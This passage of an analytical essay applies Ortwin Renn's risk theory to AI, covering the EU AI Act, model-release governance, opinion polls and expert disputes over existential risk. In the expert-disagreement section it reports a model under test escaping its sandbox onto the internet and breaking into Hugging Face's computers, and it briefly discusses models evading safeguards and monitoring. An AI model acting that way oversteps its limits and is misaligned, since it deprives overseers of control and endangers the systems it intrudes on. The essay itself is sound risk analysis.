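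AI probably counts as a systemic risk in Renn's sense where many organisations depend on the same few models. The case for counting loss of control as a systemic risk is more speculative, because it depends on a tipping point that nobody has located. The term "systemic" describes how harm would spread more than how likely it is. Electricity and the internet have most of the same features, and few people think society should do without them.

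### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but defines it differently. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models.

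A model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its autonomy or its number of users. In either case, the provider must assess and reduce the risks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

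Hacker and colleagues think this definition is too narrow. AI models that invent facts or discriminate could do great damage if enough institutions relied on them. But less advanced models also do both, so the harm may not be "specific" to the most advanced ones and may fall outside the Act. The computing threshold could also miss a small system in critical infrastructure and catch a large model that hardly anybody uses. They add that decades of research on financial crises have focused on how institutions interact, while a definition based on the capabilities of a single model leaves those interactions out.

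Renn's definition does not have this problem, because none of the features in it depends on how capable a model is. If every bank in a country used the same simple program to decide who gets a loan, Renn could call the danger systemic, but the AI Act's rules on systemic risk would not apply to the program.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is closer to his approach. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess their effects on elections, fundamental rights and children, however simple their technology is. Hacker and colleagues consider this law better at identifying systemic risk than the AI Act.

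The AI Act's approach has the advantage of being easier to apply, though, because a law has to specify what a particular company must do, and a regulator can check how much computing power went into a model more easily than whether its effects are "ambiguous". The Act's introductory text also mentions dangers that Renn's lists leave out, including AI models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models. It also mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city, which is close to his idea of a cascade.

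Uuk and colleagues had earlier used the Act's definition to organise the academic literature. They started with 1,781 documents, selected 86 and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including control, democracy, the economy, the environment and warfare. They did not judge how plausible any of these risks were, so a risk's inclusion means only that researchers have discussed it.

A society cannot use a list or a computing threshold to decide which harms it should accept. Testers can measure how persuasive a model's political messages are, but whether the effect on an election would be serious enough to keep the model off the market is partly a question of values. A technical benchmark can hide the fact that someone has made that value judgment. Renn's approach to risk governance, the institutions and procedures by which a society deals with risks, makes such judgments explicit.

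### Deciding whether to release a model

Renn recommends a different response to each of the obstacles he identified in *Das Risikoparadox*: expert analysis for complexity, precaution and resilience (the ability to keep going or recover when something fails) for uncertainty, and public deliberation for ambiguity. His analytic-deliberative discourse combines all three.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful new model, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's permission, and the company can't get the copies back if it later discovers a problem.

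The experts would start with what the model can do and how it might cause harm. Biologists could estimate how much it would help a beginner produce a dangerous germ, and security researchers how much it would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Renn lists several methods for this, including the group Delphi, in which small groups of experts answer the same questions and then explain why their answers differ. Even if they never agree, their explanations can show what evidence is needed. More tests could help settle a disagreement about the model's abilities, but estimating how many criminals would use it takes a different kind of evidence.

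Some uncertainty would remain, and here precaution favours reversible steps. The company could first offer the model only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It could publish the weights later if nothing alarming happened. Resilience would mean preparing for these precautions to fail. For example, hospitals could make sure they can still treat patients while their computers are down.

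People could accept all this evidence and still disagree about whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them would help universities and small companies, including those in poorer countries, but some of the risk would fall on people who never use the model. Renn would invite organised groups, such as companies and charities, to round tables and hearings, and other citizens to assemblies and juries. He wants participants to judge by arguments rather than positions or interests, to consider fairness and the common good as well as economic performance, and to agree on the rules for reaching a decision. A regulator or government would still have to make the decision and answer for it.

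The procedure has an obvious weakness in this case, because the company knows far more about its model than the other participants do. Independent experts would need enough access to run their own tests, or the citizens would be in much the same position as the shopper with the apples.

### Is deliberation too slow?

Developers often release new models within months of the last ones, and public deliberation takes much longer. The DiDaT project took two years. Its editors hoped the results would be useful for ten years, though Scholz and colleagues admitted this might be too ambitious. They signed the preface in March 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A citizens' assembly that started work when a company announced a model could easily finish after the company had released the next one.

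The best reply is to hold most of the debate before the model exists. Citizens and interest groups could decide in advance which test results should delay a release, who should carry out the tests and what should happen if the experts disagree. When a company finished a model, the testers would only have to check it against those conditions, and the assembly could meet every year to revise them. This fits Renn's call in Hohenheim for forward-looking policy advice and for crisis teams drawn from several disciplines. The DiDaT project also gives some reason to think that deliberation can cope with disruption. The pandemic prevented it from holding large in-person meetings after June 2020, but most of its working groups finished with little delay.

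The philosopher Sabine Ammon points out in the BBAW volume that AI's effects are difficult to foresee in the early stages of research, but that by the later stages developers have committed themselves to a path and changes are expensive. An assembly that met before a model existed would therefore probably overlook some of its dangers. The rules would need a default response, such as a short delay, for when testers find a dangerous ability that nobody had considered.

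Preparing in advance helps much less with competition. A company that waits for the tests may lose customers to a competitor in a country that requires no tests, and a German citizens' assembly has no authority over a developer in California or Beijing. The EU can set conditions for access to its own market, but once someone elsewhere publishes a model's weights, people in Europe can download them too.

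## By his standards, is AI risk feared too much or neglected?

Renn lists some dangers that people overrate and others that they underrate. AI could arguably go on either list, though he has put it on neither.

### Two readings of the thesis

On the first reading, people fear AI too much. It has most of the features that make a danger seem large in Renn's account. It is new, companies introduced it without asking anyone's consent, and hardly anybody can check what experts say about it. The worst outcome is easy to imagine, since films have for decades shown machines turning on their makers. A sudden loss of control resembles a reactor accident, Renn's example of looming danger, while slower harms such as biased recruitment software resemble creeping dangers.

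On the second reading, people fear AI too little because its risks are systemic. As with Renn's other systemic risks, users see the benefits at once and the damage late or not at all. People who use a chatbot every working day also have a reason to play down the danger, because taking it seriously would mean changing their habits.

We would expect widespread fear of AI under the first reading and indifference under the second. Renn gives no rule for choosing between the readings, just as he gives none for antibiotic resistance, so neither result in a poll could count against his thesis as a whole.

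The reasons people fear something, or don't, do not show whether it is dangerous. A German who gave up beef in January 2001 because of frightening pictures on television had a poor reason, but that didn't change how many people were already incubating vCJD. If films explain why some people fear AI, habit and convenience explain equally well why others don't, and it would be odd to treat only the first explanation as a refutation.

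The psychology does show that public fear is weak evidence of danger, since people would probably feel much of it whether the danger was large or small. Estimating the size of the danger requires other evidence, and Renn usually relies on mortality statistics.

### What the road deaths can't tell us

About 2,800 people die on German roads each year. An AI disaster that killed 1% of Germans would kill about 835,000. Its expected yearly toll, which is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability of the disaster in a given year, would equal the road toll if that probability were about 1 in 300. The table also includes probabilities ten times higher and ten times lower. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from AI.

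| Yearly probability | Expected deaths per year | Chance of ten years without the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | about 28,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 300 | about 2,800 | 97% |
| 1 in 3,000 | about 280 | 99.7% |

The disaster ranges from a tenth as bad as road traffic to ten times as bad, depending on the row. Ten years without a disaster would be unsurprising in all three cases, so a clean record hardly helps to choose between them. For road traffic, by contrast, the police can count thousands of deaths every year, and one year's total is a good guide to the next. A longer record of AI wouldn't help much, because the systems change so quickly that the early years would describe a different technology.

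The absence of AI deaths on Renn's scale therefore does not show that fear of AI is exaggerated, and the size of the imagined disaster does not show that the risk is neglected. Either judgment requires the probability of such a disaster, which is unknown and has to be estimated from tests, near misses and arguments about how it would unfold.

### What people say about AI

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The sample was 1,202 people, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

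The wording matters a great deal here, because "could potentially" includes even small chances. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can truthfully say that she is concerned. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race, 41% said they were. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The three polls differ in more than their wording, but a reader who saw only the 73% would overestimate how many people expect extinction.

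Questions about speed avoid this problem. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a research organisation, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. But these answers don't show what people are afraid of. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

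Worry about AI has not closely followed its progress. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. In June 2026 it was 52% again, although AI systems had become far more capable. Either people overreacted in 2023, or they have underreacted since, or the question mostly measures a general attitude to new technology.

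Politics also affects how much people worry about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The danger is the same for both groups, so at least one of them is judging it by something other than the evidence. This fits Renn's point that people notice what suits their self-image.

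All of these are polls of Americans, and Renn's claims are mainly about Germans, who may well answer differently.

### Worry, priority and action

People who worry this much have not overlooked AI, but they may still tolerate the danger with the shrug that Renn described in Hohenheim. Whether they do is better judged by their priorities and actions than by their worries.

Jain's poll is the best evidence on priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among the 27% who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, fewer than one in ten named it. Jain's title attributes this to not caring, which is too harsh. A voter with two choices may name rent and health care because she thinks politicians can do something about them, and the poll came before the alarming news of the following autumn. Some respondents may have said "likely" without meaning it. But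 those who did mean it seem to be shrugging off the risk in exactly the way Renn describes.

By September, Americans sounded less resigned. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation. However, it is easy to agree with a pollster, so a vote for one candidate over another on this issue would be better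 evidence.

Governments have talked more than they have acted, with the EU's AI Act as the main exception among the rules discussed so far. JETZT's *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* (2026), an Austrian magazine article, reports that AI drew the most attention of any topic in the UN Secretary-General's September speech to the General Assembly. A group of states including Austria has called for independent tests before release, for governments to tell each other about serious incidents, and for an international body that could set binding standards and call emergency meetings. These demands have not yet become rules. Ortutay and Sanders write that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

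The developers' behaviour is odder, because some of their leaders have called for a slowdown while their companies go on building. The Austrian journalist Bretschneider (2026), in *Aufgeschobene Apokalypse*, jokes that saving humanity is their highest priority, right after staying ahead of China, leading the market and going public at a valuation of billions. One defence is that a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But the traders of 2008 stayed in the market by the same reasoning, and it did not make them any safer.

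Renn can infer neglect of climate change from slow action because scientists know fairly well how large the danger is. He could not do the same with AI, where the size of the danger is not well known. Doing little about AI would be neglect if the probability of disaster were in the top row of the table, but might be quite reasonable if it were in the bottom row or far below it. Without that number, the clearest sign of neglect is that people do much less than their own stated beliefs would require.

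### What the experts disagree about

In September 2026 the German press agency dpa reported warnings from inside AI companies, in an article the Ostfriesen-Zeitung published as *KI-Forscher*. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the big developers of playing with people's lives. He expected AI systems that could hack anything and gain real power and resources. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping AI in line with human interests, put the chance that AI kills humanity in the coming decade at more than 10%. OpenAI's research chief, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution but also saw a reason to continue rapid research, since people would need AI to defend them against other AI.

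If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over ten years, the expected deaths in Germany alone come to about 835,000 a year, some 300 times the number killed on the roads. Even if his estimate were 100 times too high, the expected deaths from AI would still be about three times those from traffic. This is a strong reason to find out whether he is right but only a weak reason to believe him, because the calculation gives an enormous result for any imagined extinction that somebody considers more than a tiny possibility.

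Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) distrust such figures altogether. Their review, from the ITAS project on uncontrollable AI, covers 81 papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results in two large databases of academic journals. They found that many of the papers calculated probabilities and dates for events that nobody knows how to model, which made the forecasts look more objective than they were. Many also assumed that AI would become conscious or sentient, without showing how. Almost none discussed the chips, money, server farms and politics that AI depends on. They conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that politicians should prioritize.

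Their complaint about consciousness is a fair criticism of the papers, but it weakens the worry itself less. In the dpa report, an OpenAI model under test got out of its closed environment and onto the internet, then broke into the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face. It was only looking for the answer to its test question. A system can get out of control in this sense without being conscious.

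The review also covers a narrow set of texts. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, before these incidents, and looked for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They would have missed a technical paper on how models evade their safeguards if it didn't use these or closely related terms. They also excluded blogs, books and commentaries, although they cite an earlier finding that these dominate the debate. They concede that critics of the existential-risk view also seem to publish elsewhere. They have shown that much of the journal literature is badly argued, but a conclusion can be true even if most published arguments for it are bad.

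The more useful point in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is about chips and server farms, because it bears on whether people could step in. The essay calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because such a system would run into physical limits and partly because researchers would have several natural opportunities to intervene. A model needs electricity and computers, and the owner of those computers can switch them off. But Coxon's scenario assumes that the model could take over other computers before anybody noticed.

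The Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. The model did no damage, so people still had time to correct the error. But according to dpa, it showed how far such systems can go without their developers noticing, and people can't use a chance to intervene if they don't know they have it. Researchers can test whether monitoring improves faster than the models' ability to avoid it, and the results would be better evidence about the probability than another survey of experts' guesses.

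### Do doomsday scenarios distract from present harm?

German-language media spent much of September 2026 on a different objection. Rhein-Zeitung's *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026) asked whether AI would wipe out humanity or whether doomsday scenarios were diverting attention from the real dangers. In the Austrian commentary *Menschliche Dummheit ist gefährlicher als Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Human stupidity is more dangerous than artificial intelligence"), Zettel (2026) argued that the dangers lie elsewhere than technology companies would like people to believe. On 1 October, Stoppel (2026) reported in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* that critics suspect AI company bosses' warnings are calculated, a practice known as "doom trolling".

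One of the two objections concerns motives. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, which may please investors. That is a good reason not to take the company's word for it. Most Americans already don't, since 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But a self-interested warning can still be correct, and it is harder to attribute that motive to someone like Coxon, who gave up his job.

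The other objection, from Bareis and colleagues, is that politicians and the public have limited attention, so whatever they give to one possible future they take from another problem. Their examples of neglected problems include the power of the big technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. The objection is plausible for a parliament with a full timetable.

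Signs that fear of catastrophe has distracted people from everyday harms are harder to find in the polls, where the two worries seem to go together. In the AP-NORC survey, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, while 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race.

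Bareis and colleagues also overstate how much fear of extinction influences politics. They say technology billionaires close to the Trump administration have made it central to American policymaking. Yet the governor of California rejected the safety bill they give as an example, and Trump opposes slowing AI development.

The objection also assumes that preventing catastrophe and preventing present harm require different work. They often do, since a stricter test for dangerous hacking ability does not help an applicant whom a biased program has rejected. But *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a way they could overlap. Besides a sudden takeover, it considers smaller harms that accumulate and gradually weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. On this account, fighting disinformation today also helps prevent catastrophe. The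 account resembles Renn's picture of systemic risk, which also includes a tipping point at an unknown location.

### Four different risks

"AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common, and Renn's distinction gives a different answer for each of them.

Job loss is the easiest risk to check, because statistical offices count jobs. Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 70% expected fewer job opportunities but only 30% feared for their own job. The gap is not necessarily wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of those who thought their own was safe. People have clearly noticed this risk.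 Employment figures will show whether they exaggerate it, though perhaps too late for workers who needed retraining.

Disinformation worries even more people, and it fits Renn's idea of creeping danger because someone who believes a false report doesn't notice being misled. That would make people likely to exaggerate the risk. But Renn's list of systemic risks includes political polarisation and the spread of radical views, and AI-generated falsehoods could contribute to both. With 84% already concerned, any neglect must be by governments and platforms.

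AI misuse includes both kinds of risk that Renn describes, those people overrate and those they underrate. When Quinnipiac asked Americans what concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Renn thinks Germans overrate crime, which would include fraud committed with AI, but underrate pathogens. In the summer of 2026, JETZT reports, researchers announced that they had used AI to create viruses that do not exist in nature. They took care that these could infect only E. coli bacteria, but others might not take that precaution. By Renn's standards, people may therefore worry too much about AI-assisted fraud and too little about AI-assisted pathogens.

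Renn's statistics are least useful for judging loss of control, which also shows the widest gap between what people believe and what they prioritize. If its probability is not negligible, it is the best candidate for a danger that people tolerate with little concern. The evidence that the probability is not negligible consists of a few incidents without serious damage and the judgement of people who build the systems. That is enough to justify independent tests, which would be worth their cost even if the chance of disaster were well below Hubinger's estimate.
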